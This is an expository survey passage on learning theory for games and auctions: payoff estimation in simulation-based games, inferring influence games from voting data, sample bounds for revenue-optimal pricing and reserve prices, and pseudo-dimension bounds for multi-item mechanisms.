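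Sometimes the hardest part is collecting data about the outside world, such as what bidders in an auction are willing to pay. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, therefore count sampled conditions separately from simulator runs. The analyst can reuse the same 1,798 sampled sets of bidders for all 100 profiles, because adding up the failure probabilities doesn't require the estimates to be independent.

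Estimating each payoff separately is impossible when players have infinitely many actions. *Competing Prediction Algorithms* (2018) considers players who choose prediction rules from classes of limited dimension. If d is the sum of these dimensions, a sample of size proportional to d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate all the payoffs simultaneously to within ε. An approximate equilibrium of the estimated game is then also an approximate equilibrium of the true game.

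### Sampling less where less is enough

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest payoffs possible. Cousins and his co-authors use Bennett's inequality, which takes the variance v into account. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a game with N payoffs, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) · (1/(3ε) + v/ε²).

If every payoff in the ten-action game has a standard deviation of 0.1, this gives 192 runs per profile instead of 1,798. The analyst rarely knows the variances in advance, so the paper's algorithm estimates them as it samples. It runs the simulator in growing batches and stops sampling a profile once its payoff estimates are accurate enough. The savings are large when only a few profiles are noisy, and small when nearly all are. The paper also shows that no method that estimates every payoff to within ε can do much better.

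An analyst who wants only pure equilibria can reduce sampling further by ignoring profiles that some player would clearly want to deviate from. Areyan Viqueira and co-authors stop sampling a player's payoff in a profile once the estimated payoff of another action is higher by more than twice the current margin of error. They claimed that this preserves the guarantee about 2ε-equilibria of the estimated game, and a 2020 paper repeated the claim. Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022) give a counterexample in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*.

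Suppose a player has two actions, truly worth 2 and 1, the opponent has only one action, and ε = 0.2. After an early batch, the worse action looks so bad that the algorithm stops sampling it, which freezes its estimate at 1.45. Later samples lower the estimate for the better action to 1.8. The worse action now appears to be worth only 0.35 less than the better one, within 2ε. The true difference is 1, more than 4ε, although neither estimate was ever outside its margin of error.

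The old rule is still safe for exact pure equilibria of the estimated game, but that game may not have any. The corrected rule requires a larger gap before it stops sampling.

Mixed equilibria need a different rule, because a mixed equilibrium may include a profile that some player wants to leave. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. One player regrets their choice in every profile, yet the only equilibrium gives all four profiles equal probability. Mishra and his co-authors also give a rule that is safe for mixed equilibria, with a slightly weaker guarantee. In some experiments, their algorithms needed up to 50% fewer simulator runs than the method of Cousins and his co-authors to find equilibria of similar quality.

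Finding one approximate equilibrium can take far less information than finding them all. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) summarizes what is known about two-player zero-sum games. In one model, each query returns the exact payoffs of all of a player's actions against any chosen mixed strategy of the opponent. A 2026 algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium with ε^(−2/3) queries, up to logarithmic factors, and no deterministic algorithm can do much better when the players have enough actions. Each query gives much more information than a single noisy run, so we can't compare this count directly with 179,800.

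Another approach is to assess how robust the computed equilibrium is. Fele and Margellos (2019), in *Probably Approximately Correct Nash Equilibrium Learning*, apply the scenario approach to games with uncertain payoffs. They compute an equilibrium from sampled states of the world, then bound the probability that including a new state would change it. The bound does not measure how close each payoff estimate is to its true average.

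### Learning to solve new games

A traffic planner may have to solve thousands of similar games, one for each day's conditions. Duan and colleagues consider a learner that trains on whole games drawn from a distribution D and produces a function h. Given the payoffs of a new game with the same players and actions, h outputs a mixed strategy for each player.

The loss of h on a game is the most that any player could gain by deviating from h's output. Computing this loss requires only the payoffs and the strategies. It avoids training h to imitate known equilibria, which would be awkward because a game may have several. Unlike the local loss, which is 0 or 1, it measures the size of the largest objection.

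The loss also changes gradually where the equilibrium jumps. If no payoff changes by more than ε, the loss of a fixed set of strategies changes by at most 2ε. A similar bound holds for small changes to the strategies. These two facts let Duan and colleagues prove that, with enough training games, the average loss on new games is close to the average loss in training. To learn a function within ε of the best one in a class H, it is enough to have

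m ≥ (18/ε²) · (ln(2/δ) + ln N),

where N is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of H to within ε/6. This assumes that the learner can find the function with the lowest training loss, which is usually impractical for a neural network.

The guarantee applies to the average loss over games drawn from D, so an average loss of 0.001 still allows one game in a hundred to have a loss of 0.1. It also does not ensure that H contains a good function. Because exact equilibria can change discontinuously with the payoffs, Duan and colleagues leave open whether a class of limited complexity can reach a loss of zero.

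In experiments, they trained a neural network on about 18,000 games from each of several families. The two-player games had 300 actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. On new games, the network's average loss ranged from about 0.0000003 to 0.0003, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for random strategies. It solved each test set in under half a second. Standard algorithms took between one second and several minutes to reach the same accuracy, and some had not reached it after 100,000 steps. Two slower algorithms with worst-case guarantees also finished sooner when they started from the network's output.

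Some of these families were very easy, however. In the voting games, ties go to the candidate with the lowest number, so everyone voting for candidate 1 is always an equilibrium, whatever the voters want. In the traveller's dilemma, everyone asking for the lowest amount is always an equilibrium. A function that ignored the payoffs could therefore have had zero loss in both families.

The theorem doesn't explain the results either. Duan and colleagues bound N for their network using a general count in which the number of payoffs is an exponent. Their two-player games had 180,000 payoffs, so the bound requires vastly more than the 18,000 training games they used.

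### Inferring a game from what people do

Outside a simulator, an observer often sees how people act but not what they gain. Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, try to recover a game from joint actions alone, such as the yes and no votes of a group of senators. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours in a network. Honorio and Ortiz use linear influence games, in which player i chooses xᵢ = +1 or −1 and receives

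xᵢ · (sum over neighbours j of wᵢⱼxⱼ − bᵢ).

The weight wᵢⱼ measures how strongly j influences i, and player i prefers +1 if the weighted sum exceeds the threshold bᵢ.

A useful game must explain the observed actions without having many other equilibria. Requiring only that every observed vote be an equilibrium is not enough, because setting all the weights and thresholds to zero achieves this for any data. Every player is then indifferent, so all 2^n joint actions are equilibria.

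Honorio and Ortiz therefore assume that, with probability q, the players' joint action is a random pure equilibrium, and otherwise it is a random non-equilibrium. They look for the game and q that make the data most likely. Suppose three senators vote on ten bills and are unanimous on nine. If the game's only equilibria are "all yes" and "all no", and q = 0.9, each unanimous outcome has probability 0.45 and each of the other six has probability about 0.017. The game with all weights at zero gives every outcome a probability of 1/8. The data are about 13,500 times as likely under the first game as under the second.

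Even unlimited data of this kind can reveal only the set of equilibria and q, provided that each equilibrium is more likely than each non-equilibrium. Many different games can share that set. Suppose all thresholds are zero, and consider two games:

- Senators 1 and 2 give senator 3's vote twice the weight of each other's, and senator 3 weighs both of theirs equally.
- Senators 1 and 2 follow only each other, and senator 3 follows senator 1.

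Both games have exactly two equilibria, "all yes" and "all no", so voting records can't distinguish the games. But if a party leader forced senator 3 to vote no, the other two would also have to vote no in the first game, while in the second they could both keep voting yes.

This limits what one can conclude from the game that Honorio and Ortiz learned from votes in the 110th US Congress (2007–2009). In that game, senators mostly influence members of their own party, and Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, John McCain and Joe Biden have little direct influence on others. Honorio and Ortiz suggest this is because the four were busy running for president. They also caution that the data can't confirm individual links, and another game with the same equilibria might show different ones.

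Maximizing the likelihood exactly is difficult because it requires counting equilibria. Honorio and Ortiz prove that linear influence games usually have few equilibria, so a learner can reasonably concentrate on making the observed actions equilibria. One of their methods does this by fitting a separate logistic regression for each player, which predicts that player's vote from everyone else's. This method runs in polynomial time, and they tested their approach with up to 100 players.

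*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) estimates the set of all payoff matrices for which the players' strategies form an exact or approximate equilibrium, rather than choosing one game. An analyst can then check whether a prediction holds for every game in the set.

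## Learning the price or auction for a single item

A seller who sets a price from past data wants revenue, whereas the learners in earlier sections looked for outcomes that few coalitions, buyers or players would object to. Each sample is now one buyer's value for the item, or a list of all the bidders' values in one auction, and a price is judged by its average revenue.

*Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states this goal in PAC form. Let r* be the highest expected revenue that a seller who knew the value distribution could earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned price must earn at least (1 − ε)r* in expectation from a new buyer. In this section, ε is therefore a share of revenue rather than of cases. Much of the earlier work instead averages revenue over the samples as well as the new buyer, so it has no δ.

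### Prices, reserves and Myerson's auction

Suppose a seller offers one buyer an item at a take-it-or-leave-it price p. If F(p) is the probability that the buyer's value is below p, the expected revenue is p(1 − F(p)). Economists call the price that maximizes this revenue the monopoly price. For values uniform on [0, 1], the expected revenue is p(1 − p), so the monopoly price is 1/2 and yields an expected revenue of 1/4.

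With several bidders, the seller can hold a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. No bidder can gain by bidding anything other than their true value, because their bid affects only whether they win, not what they pay. The seller can also set a reserve price, the lowest price at which they will sell. With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the seller earns 1/3 on average without a reserve and 5/12 with a reserve of 1/2.

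Roger Myerson worked out the optimal auction for known distributions in 1981. It compares bidders by their virtual values,

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where f is the density of the bidder's values. In the simplest case, in which virtual values rise with values, the bidder with the highest virtual value wins, provided it isn't negative, and pays the lowest value with which they would still have won. If all the bidders have the same distribution, this is a second-price auction with the monopoly price as the reserve.

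If the distributions differ, the highest bidder may lose. Suppose bidder 1's values are uniform on [0, 1] and bidder 2's are uniform on [0, 2]. Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If bidder 1 bids 0.7 and bidder 2 bids 1.1, their virtual values are 0.4 and 0.2, so bidder 1 wins and pays 0.6. This handicap makes bidder 2, who usually has the higher value, pay more when they win.

### Why the distribution needs restrictions

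Cole and Roughgarden give an example of why no finite sample size is enough for every distribution. The buyer's value is M² with probability 1/M and 0 otherwise. The best price is M², which earns M on average. If M = 1,000, one buyer in a thousand will pay a million, and 100 samples are all zeros about 90% of the time. The seller then has to guess M. A price of 10,000 would earn 1% of the optimum, and a price above a million would earn nothing. For any sample size, a large enough M causes the same problem.

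Researchers therefore restrict how slowly demand can fall as the price rises. The hazard rate f(v)/(1 − F(v)) is the rate at which the remaining buyers drop out as the price passes v.

- A distribution has a monotone hazard rate (MHR) if this rate never falls as v rises. Uniform and exponential distributions are MHR. The exponential, with a constant hazard rate, has the heaviest tail in the class.
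- A distribution is regular if the virtual value never falls as v rises. Every MHR distribution is regular, but regular distributions can have much heavier tails. The heaviest has a probability of 1/(v + 1) that the value is at least v.

Under an MHR distribution, the monopoly price sells with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. Under the heaviest-tailed regular distribution, a price of v earns expected revenue of v/(v + 1). This rises towards 1 as the price increases and the chance of a sale shrinks, so no price is best.

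### What one sample is worth

If values are uniform on [0, 1] and the seller posts one sampled value v as the price, the expected revenue is the average of v(1 − v), which is 1/6, or two-thirds of the optimal expected revenue.

For any regular distribution, the expected revenue of this method is at least half of the optimum. Let R(q) be the revenue from the price that sells with probability q. The sale probability of a sampled value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the expected revenue is the area under R. A distribution is regular exactly when R is concave, and a concave curve lies on or above the triangle that joins its peak to the two ends of the base. This triangle has base 1 and height equal to the optimal revenue, so its area is half of the optimum. In the uniform example, R(q) = q(1 − q), which has a peak of 1/4 and an area of 1/6.

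Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan (2015), in *Revenue maximization with a single sample*, used this idea to build auctions that set reserve prices from the bids of randomly chosen participants. Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden (2014), in *Making the Most of Your Samples*, proved that no deterministic rule using one sample can guarantee more than half of the optimal revenue for every regular distribution.

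Posting the sampled value as the price does badly when buyers' values are nearly identical. If all values lie between 100 and 100.01, a new buyer refuses the sampled price half the time, which a small discount avoids. Huang and his co-authors prove that posting 85% of the sampled value earns at least 58.9% of the optimum for every MHR distribution, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee more than about 68%. In the uniform example, this 15% discount raises the revenue from 0.167 to 0.184.

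According to *Learning Reserve Prices in Second-Price Auctions* (2019), a second sample raises the guarantee for regular distributions only to 50.9% of the optimal revenue. The seller posts the higher sampled value if it is at least twice the lower one, and otherwise posts the lower one. For uniform values, this rule earns 3/16, or 75% of the optimum. It is the simplest case of empirical revenue maximization, which picks the price that would have earned the most from the sampled buyers.

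### Samples for near-optimal revenue

The table shows the number of samples needed to earn a 1 − ε fraction of the optimal revenue, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. With n bidders, each sample contains one value per bidder, and the bidders' distributions may differ. The one-buyer rates come mainly from Huang and his co-authors. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, proved the rates in the last column.

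| Values | One buyer | n bidders, known before 2019 | n bidders, since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHR | 1/ε^(3/2) | at least n/ε^(1/2) and 1/ε^(3/2), at most n/ε³ | n/ε² |
| Regular | 1/ε³ | at least n/ε and 1/ε³, at most n/ε⁴ | n/ε³ |
| Between 1 and H | H/ε² | at least H/ε², at most nH/ε³ | nH/ε² |
| Between 0 and 1, absolute error ε | 1/ε² | at least 1/ε², at most n/ε³ | n/ε² |

For ε = 0.01 and one buyer, the main term is 1,000 for MHR distributions and a million for regular ones. The 1,000 is surprisingly low because estimating the revenue from even one given price to within 1% takes on the order of 10,000 samples. A seller can therefore find a nearly optimal price without knowing its revenue that precisely.

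This is possible because the errors for similar prices are correlated. In the uniform example, a price of 0.6 earns 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the best price of 0.5. An unusually low sample makes both prices look worse, so it rarely changes their order. The price of 0.6 looks better only if fewer than one-sixth of the sampled buyers who would pay 0.5 have values below 0.6. The true share is one-fifth. With 1,000 samples, the probability of this mistake is about 3%. If the seller tested each price on a separate group of 1,000 buyers, the probability would be about 21%.

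Huang and his co-authors prove that under an MHR distribution, R is curved enough that a price whose sale probability differs from the best price's by d loses at least d²/4 of the optimum. A price that loses a share L therefore differs from the best one by at most 2√L in sale probability. Comparing the two prices depends mainly on the samples that fall between them. There are at most on the order of √L·m of these, so their number fluctuates by about √(√L·m). For the worse price to look better, the number has to be off by about L·m, which becomes unlikely once m exceeds 1/L^(3/2). Losses smaller than ε don't matter, so about 1/ε^(3/2) samples are enough.

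### Two markets that are hard to tell apart

To prove that regular distributions need about 1/ε³ samples, Huang and his co-authors construct two similar markets that need different prices. In market A, a buyer's value is at least v with probability 1/(v + 1). For ε = 0.01, market B is identical up to a value of about 15.7 but has a thinner tail far above it. Earning within 3% of the optimum requires a price of at least 32.3 in market A and at most 30.4 in market B. If a pricing rule averages 99% of the optimum in both markets, the price it sets therefore usually shows which market the samples came from.

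Only 6% of values are above 15.7, and the densities of those values differ by at most about 13% between the markets. In general, both percentages are proportional to ε. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 1/ε² samples from the high range, and only a share of samples proportional to ε falls in that range, so the total needed is about 1/ε³.

The paper states that reaching 99% of the optimum takes at least 1,935 samples, but its proof underestimates how much the two markets differ. Calculating the difference exactly and applying the same method gives a lower bound of about 1,450.

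### More bidders, more distributions

Cole and Roughgarden were the first to show that when bidders' distributions differ, the number of samples needed for near-optimal revenue must grow with the number of bidders. One sample from each bidder is still enough for a quarter of the optimal revenue. If all bidders share one regular distribution, the number of samples needed for near-optimal revenue depends only on ε.

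Guo and his co-authors prove the lower bounds using a default winner, whose value the seller knows. Each of the other n − 1 bidders has one of two similar distributions. Each of these bidders' values falls in a certain range with probability about 1/n, and a bidder with such a value should beat the default winner under only one of the two distributions. The seller has to work out which distribution each bidder has, but only about one in n of a bidder's samples helps, so the bounds include a factor of n.

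The natural upper-bound method is to run Myerson's auction as if the sampled values were the whole distribution, but a few very high samples can make it choose a poor auction. Earlier remedies ignored some of the highest samples, and the number to ignore depended on the class of distributions. Guo and his co-authors reduce the estimated probability q that a bidder's value is at least v by roughly √(q(1 − q)/m), so that with high probability the adjusted probability is slightly below the true one at every value. They then run the optimal auction for the adjusted distribution. An earlier theorem shows that an auction designed for lower values earns at least as much when the true values are higher, so the revenue is at least the optimum for the adjusted distribution, which is close to the true optimum. The same algorithm achieves all four rates in the table without knowing which class applies.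 Bounds based on the pseudo-dimension of classes of auctions had required at least 1/ε³ samples.

A seller can avoid the dependence on n by learning a single reserve price for all bidders. *Learning Reserve Prices in Second-Price Auctions* shows that this takes about as many samples as learning a price for one buyer. But Cole and Roughgarden point out that when the bidders' value distributions differ, the best such auction may earn only half as much as Myerson's auction.

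The number of samples needed also depends on the seller's objective. *Sample Complexity of Posted Pricing for a Single Item* (2024) studies a seller who makes offers to n buyers in turn. If the seller wants the item to go to someone who values it highly, and buyers' values are independent, about 1/ε² samples are enough, whatever n is.

### Learning curves for a fixed distribution

In all these bounds, the worst distribution can change with the sample size. In Cole and Roughgarden's example, M must increase with the sample size to keep the problem hard. If M stays at 1,000, then 10,000 samples almost certainly include a buyer who will pay a million, and the problem becomes easy.

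In *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (April 2026), Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues fix the distribution and ask how fast the gap between optimal and expected revenue shrinks as the number of samples m grows. The constants in their rates may depend on the distribution, which a PAC guarantee does not allow.

| Distribution of one buyer's values | How fast the gap can shrink |
|---|---|
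| Finitely many possible values | exponentially, like e^(−cm) |
| Unlimited but separate values, such as whole cents, with a best price | almost exponentially |
| Any values in a bounded range | faster than 1/√m, but by no fixed margin |
| Any values, with a best price | almost as fast as 1/√m |
| Finite optimal revenue that no price achieves | may be arbitrarily slow |

The worst-case PAC rates are about 1/m^(2/3) for MHR distributions, 1/m^(1/3) for regular ones and √(H/m) for values between 1 and H. The learning curve for a regular distribution with a best price therefore eventually falls much faster than the 1/m^(1/3) PAC rate. The heaviest-tailed regular distribution has no best price, so this comparison doesn't apply to it. Hanneke and his co-authors leave open the exact rates for regular and MHR distributions, and for several bidders.

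They also found a distribution for which empirical revenue maximization never settles on a good price. The buyer's value is usually 1, but it is 4^k with a probability proportional to 1/4^k, for every whole number k. A price of 1 earns 1, and the probabilities are low enough that no higher price earns more than 1/2. But a sample of 4^k buyers has a fixed chance of including at least two with a value of 4^k, and when it does, the price 4^k appears to earn at least 2 per buyer. This keeps happening as the sample grows, each time with a higher price. They solve this by choosing a higher price only if it earns more on the sample than every lower one, by a margin that shrinks with the sample size.

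The PAC bound is still the safer guide for a seller with a fixed amount of data, because a learning curve may begin its exponential fall only after a number of samples that the seller cannot know.

### Yes-or-no answers instead of values

Jin and colleagues also consider a seller who learns only whether each buyer accepts the posted price. They call this observation a pricing query. In November 2026, they worked out the extent to which pricing queries can replace value samples for one buyer.

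Without value samples, no fixed number of queries is always enough, even if values are uniform on some interval inside [0, 1]. If buyers refuse every price tried so far, their values could be slightly below the lowest of those prices or a billion times lower. A single value sample solves this problem by indicating roughly what range to search.

The table includes two broader classes, quasi-MHR and quasi-regular distributions. A distribution is quasi-MHR if its average hazard rate from 0 to v never falls as v rises, even if the hazard rate itself sometimes falls. Quasi-regular distributions relax regularity in a similar way. All the entries also have a factor of log(1/δ).

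| Class | Value samples alone | Queries after one value sample |
|---|---|---|
| MHR | 1/ε^(3/2) | 1/ε² |
| Regular | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| Quasi-MHR | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Quasi-regular | 1/ε³ | ln(1/ε)/ε³ |

For MHR distributions, queries don't benefit from correlated errors, because each query goes to a different buyer. This resembles the test with separate groups of buyers, where the risk of preferring the wrong price was 21% instead of 3%.

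Whether a seller can gradually trade queries for samples depends on the class of distributions. For quasi-MHR distributions, a seller can choose any c between 0 and 1 and use about 1/ε^(2−c) samples and 1/ε^(2+c) queries. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, a seller could use 100 samples with a million queries, or 1,000 samples with 100,000 queries. With on the order of 10,000 samples, the seller needs no queries. MHR and regular distributions don't allow this gradual tradeoff. A seller with a small fixed fraction of the samples needed to learn without queries still needs about as many queries as a seller with one sample.

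Whether MHR distributions need fewer pricing queries than regular ones also depends on how error is measured. *Pricing Query Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2021) found that both classes need about 1/ε² queries when values lie between 0 and 1 and the error ε is absolute. When error is measured as a fraction of the optimal revenue, MHR distributions need fewer queries, because the best price for a regular distribution may sell so rarely that buyers refuse most offers near it.

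### Values hidden by past reserves

An auctioneer's records can also leave out bidders with values below the reserve, because those bidders don't bid. The records then don't show how a lower reserve would have performed. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (Marla, Xu and Zhou, 2026) studies a seller who knows how many bidders stayed out but not their values.

Suppose the past reserve was 1, 63% of bidders stayed out, and the hazard rate above 1 is constant at 2. At least two MHR distributions fit these facts:

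- The hazard rate below 1 is constant at 1, so buyers drop out steadily as the price rises. The best reserve is then 1.
- Nobody drops out until the price reaches 1/2, after which the hazard rate is 2. The best reserve is then 1/2.

Collecting more bids at the old reserve can never show which of the two cases is right. With one buyer, a price of 1/2 would lose 18% of the optimal revenue in the first case, and a price of 1 would lose 26% in the second.

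Marla and her co-authors prove that, for MHR distributions, the seller can determine the best reserve from the data in two situations. In one, revenue has not yet begun to fall at the old reserve, so the best reserve is among the values the seller can see. In the other, so many bidders stayed out that the hazard rate below the old reserve must be constant. Otherwise, they recommend the reserve that minimizes the worst-case loss. For a given old reserve and number of bidders, this reserve depends only on the share who stayed out and the hazard rate just above the old reserve. It is always lower than the old reserve, and in the example it lies between 1/2 and 1. With N past bidders and a sufficiently smooth density, the worst-case loss exceeds the unavoidable minimum by on the order of 1/N^(2/5). In their tests on eBay data, reusing the old opening bid lost up to 54% of the optimal revenue.

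### Bidders who shade their bids

The results so far assume that the samples are bidders' true values. If the seller learns from past bids, bidders who return can gain by bidding less now to get a lower reserve later. Suppose a seller uses empirical revenue maximization on bids of 10, 9 and 4. A price of 9 earns the most, 18 from two buyers, so the reserve is 9. If the second bidder instead bids 4, the reserve falls to 4, which earns 12 from three buyers.

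Large samples limit this kind of manipulation. With 100 bids at each of the three values, a bidder who changes one bid can lower the reserve only to about 8.96. Deng, Lavi and colleagues (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, measure the largest proportional reduction a bidder can cause by changing k of N bids. For MHR distributions, they prove that this reduction averages at most about k·(log N)³/√N if the seller ignores a suitable share of the highest bids when choosing the price. For values between 1 and D, the bound shrinks more slowly, roughly as N^(−1/3).

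They apply this to a seller who first runs second-price auctions without a reserve, then uses the bids to set one fixed reserve for all later auctions. If each bidder takes part in only a few auctions, honest bidding is approximately an equilibrium. The first phase must be long enough that no bidder has much influence on the reserve, but short enough that the revenue lost without a reserve is a small share of total revenue.

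The guarantee is useful mainly in very large markets. Even if the hidden constant is 1 and k = 1, the MHR bound falls below 100% only when N exceeds about 24 million. The guarantee is also weak for a seller who gets much of their data from a few large bidders, because k is then large.

Bidders' incentives to shade vary between markets. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) contrasts Yahoo's advertising auctions with eBay, where buyers change between auctions and so have little reason to influence future reserves. Yahoo's engineers assumed that bidders were honest when they learned a reserve for each keyword. According to *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020), they dropped the highest bid from each auction as a precaution, but this can distort the estimated distribution and lead to a poor reserve. That paper instead sets each bidder's reserve from the other bidders' bids,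 so bidders can't lower their own reserve by shading. This requires at least two bidders, who may face different prices for the same item. Deng and his co-authors prefer a single reserve for everyone because it avoids such discrimination. Other researchers use differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no bidder's data has much effect on the price, but their methods require bounded values.

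In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, bidders bid less than their values even if they will never take part in another auction. With two bidders and values uniform on [0, 1], each bids half of their value in equilibrium. A seller who mistook these bids for values would offer a single buyer a price of 1/4 instead of 1/2 and earn 75% of the optimal revenue. Cole and Roughgarden mention work by Shuchi Chawla and colleagues on designing non-truthful auctions that earn a constant fraction of the optimal revenue and still let the seller accurately infer the distribution of values from the bids.

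*Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (2025) uses samples of bidders' values instead of their bids, and studies first-price auctions and all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay. It proves that a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate bidders' expected gains under all strategies in which a higher value never leads to a lower bid. A coordinator can then learn to recommend bidding strategies that bidders have almost no incentive to abandon. The proof assumes that bidders' values are independent, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to auctions of several items.

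## Learning auctions and contracts with many parameters

For a single item, Myerson's formula gives the optimal auction for any known, independent distributions of bidders' values. No comparable formula covers several items, even with one buyer. Suppose the buyer's values for two goods are independent and equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the pair is worth the sum of the two values. Separate prices give an expected revenue of at most 2, while a price of 3 for the pair gives 2.25 because the buyer accepts it with probability 3/4. If the values are 0 or 1 instead, separate prices of 1 give 1 in total, and no price for the pair gives more than 0.75.

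Teng and Wang (2025), in *Learning Optimal Posted Prices for a Unit-Demand Buyer*, note that the best mechanism for a single buyer may involve lotteries or an infinitely long menu, and that higher values can reduce the seller's revenue. In their example, a buyer wants at most one of two goods. Good A is worth 0.5, and good B is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. Prices of 0.5 for A and 1 for B earn 0.75 on average if an indifferent buyer takes the more expensive good. If A is instead worth 0.6 to one buyer in ten, those buyers always choose A because they gain 0.1 from it and nothing from B. The same prices are still optimal, but they earn only 0.725.

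Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik wrote in *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design* (2016) that the revenue-maximizing auction for bundles was unknown even for two bidders and two items.

A seller can't reliably find a good mechanism by searching all possible mechanisms for the one that earns the most on past data. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) considers a platform that buys a good from one person and sells it to another. For one distribution of their values, whatever the sample, some mechanism earns nothing from the sampled pairs but at least 1/4 on average from new ones. The class of all mechanisms has infinite pseudo-dimension, so profit on the sample can be a very poor guide to true profit. Researchers therefore fix a smaller class and ask how many samples are needed for the observed revenue of every mechanism in it to be close to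 its expected revenue.

### Auctions with levels

In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions*, Jamie Morgenstern and Tim Roughgarden did this for single-item auctions and for other sales in which one number describes each bidder. In their t-level auctions, each bidder has their own list of t thresholds, and a bidder's level is the number of thresholds their bid reaches. The bidder with the highest level wins if that level is at least 1, and a fixed order breaks ties. As in Myerson's auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

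| Bidder, in tie-breaking order | Thresholds |
|---|---|
| a | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| b | 1.5, 5, 9, 10 |
| c | 1.7, 3.9, 6, 7 |

If a, b and c bid 9, 7 and 5, their levels are 4, 2 and 2. Bidder a wins and pays 4, because a bid of 4 reaches level 2 and bidder a wins ties. If they instead bid 5, 7 and 6.5, their levels are 2, 2 and 3. Bidder c wins and pays 6, because c would lose a tie at level 2.

With enough levels, these auctions earn nearly as much revenue as Myerson's. The seller sets thresholds where a bidder's virtual value crosses a series of fixed steps, so bidders at the same level have similar virtual values. For values between 1 and H, on the order of (1 + ln H)/ε levels are enough to limit the loss to a fraction ε of the optimal revenue.

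To bound the pseudo-dimension, suppose there are m sampled auctions with n bidders each. The order of the nm sampled values and the nt thresholds determines who wins each auction and which threshold they pay. At most (nm + nt)^(2nt) such orders exist. Within one order, the revenue from each sample equals a single threshold, so changing the thresholds produces at most m^(nt) patterns of revenue above or below the chosen targets. Shattering the sample therefore requires

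2^m ≤ (nm + nt)^(3nt).

This limits the pseudo-dimension to order nt log(nt), which is at most 617 with two bidders and ten levels. The resulting sample bound for a near-optimal auction is larger than the later one from Guo and colleagues, but the counting argument also works when the optimal mechanism has no known description.

### Counting regions of the parameter space

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2017), in *A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization*, turned this kind of argument into a general theorem. They fix one sampled buyer and ask how profit changes as the seller varies the mechanism's parameters. For example, suppose a buyer values two goods at 5 and 3, the pair is worth the sum, and the seller has no costs. The seller's profit from prices p₁ and p₂ is then:

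| | p₂ at most 3 | p₂ above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ at most 5 | p₁ + p₂ | p₁ |
| p₁ above 5 | p₂ | 0 |

The lines p₁ = 5 and p₂ = 3 divide the plane of prices into four regions. Profit is linear within each region but jumps at the boundaries. For example, raising p₁ from 5 to 5.01 when p₂ is 3 reduces profit from 8 to 3. If the buyer wanted at most one of the goods, a third line, p₁ − p₂ = 2, would separate the prices at which they prefer good 1 from those at which they prefer good 2.

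A class of mechanisms is (d, h)-delineable if d numbers describe each mechanism and, for every possible set of buyers' values, h hyperplanes cut the space of these numbers into regions where profit is linear. (A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on.) The theorem states that such a class has a pseudo-dimension of order at most d log(dh). The proof counts regions:

1. The hyperplanes for m samples number at most mh, and they cut the space into fewer than d(mh)^d regions.
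2. Within each region, profit on every sample is linear. Comparing it with that sample's target therefore adds one more hyperplane per sample, and these m hyperplanes cut the region into fewer than d·m^d parts.
3. Within each part, every mechanism produces the same pattern of profits above and below the targets. Shattering the samples therefore requires 2^m < d(mh)^d · d·m^d.

For two goods and one additive buyer, d and h are both 2. The condition becomes 2^m < 16m⁴, which fails for all m ≥ 22, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 21.

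Counting the regions directly gives a better bound. The m samples contribute m vertical and m horizontal lines, which form at most (m + 1)² rectangles. The m target lines cut each rectangle into at most 1 + m(m + 1)/2 parts. The product of these two counts falls below 2^m at m = 15, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 14.

The pseudo-dimension of pricing two goods separately is at least 4. For one good, take a buyer with value 3 and a revenue target of 1, and another with value 4 and a target of 2. A price of 0.5 meets neither target, 1.5 meets only the first, 2.5 meets both, and 3.5 meets only the second. Two such buyers for each good, who place no value on the other good, form a shattered set of four because the two prices can be chosen independently.

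If no mechanism in the class can earn more than U, the gap between observed and true profit is of order U·√(D/m), plus a term for the confidence level, for all mechanisms at once. Here D is the pseudo-dimension and m is the number of samples. The table gives the numbers of parameters and hyperplanes for n buyers and k items.

| Class | Parameters | Hyperplanes per sample |
|---|---|---|
| One price per item, additive buyers | k | k |
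| A separate price for each buyer and item, additive buyers | nk | nk |
| Entry fee plus a price per unit, one buyer, up to u units | 2 | u(u + 1)/2 |
| Menu of ℓ lotteries, one additive buyer | ℓ(k + 1) | about (ℓ + 1)² + kℓ |
| A bonus for each possible allocation | (n + 1)^k | (n + 1)^(2k+1) |

The number of hyperplanes has little effect on the general bound, which depends on it only through a logarithm. Charging an entry fee plus a price per unit for up to four units involves five times as many hyperplanes as setting two item prices, but the bound rises only from 21 to 27.

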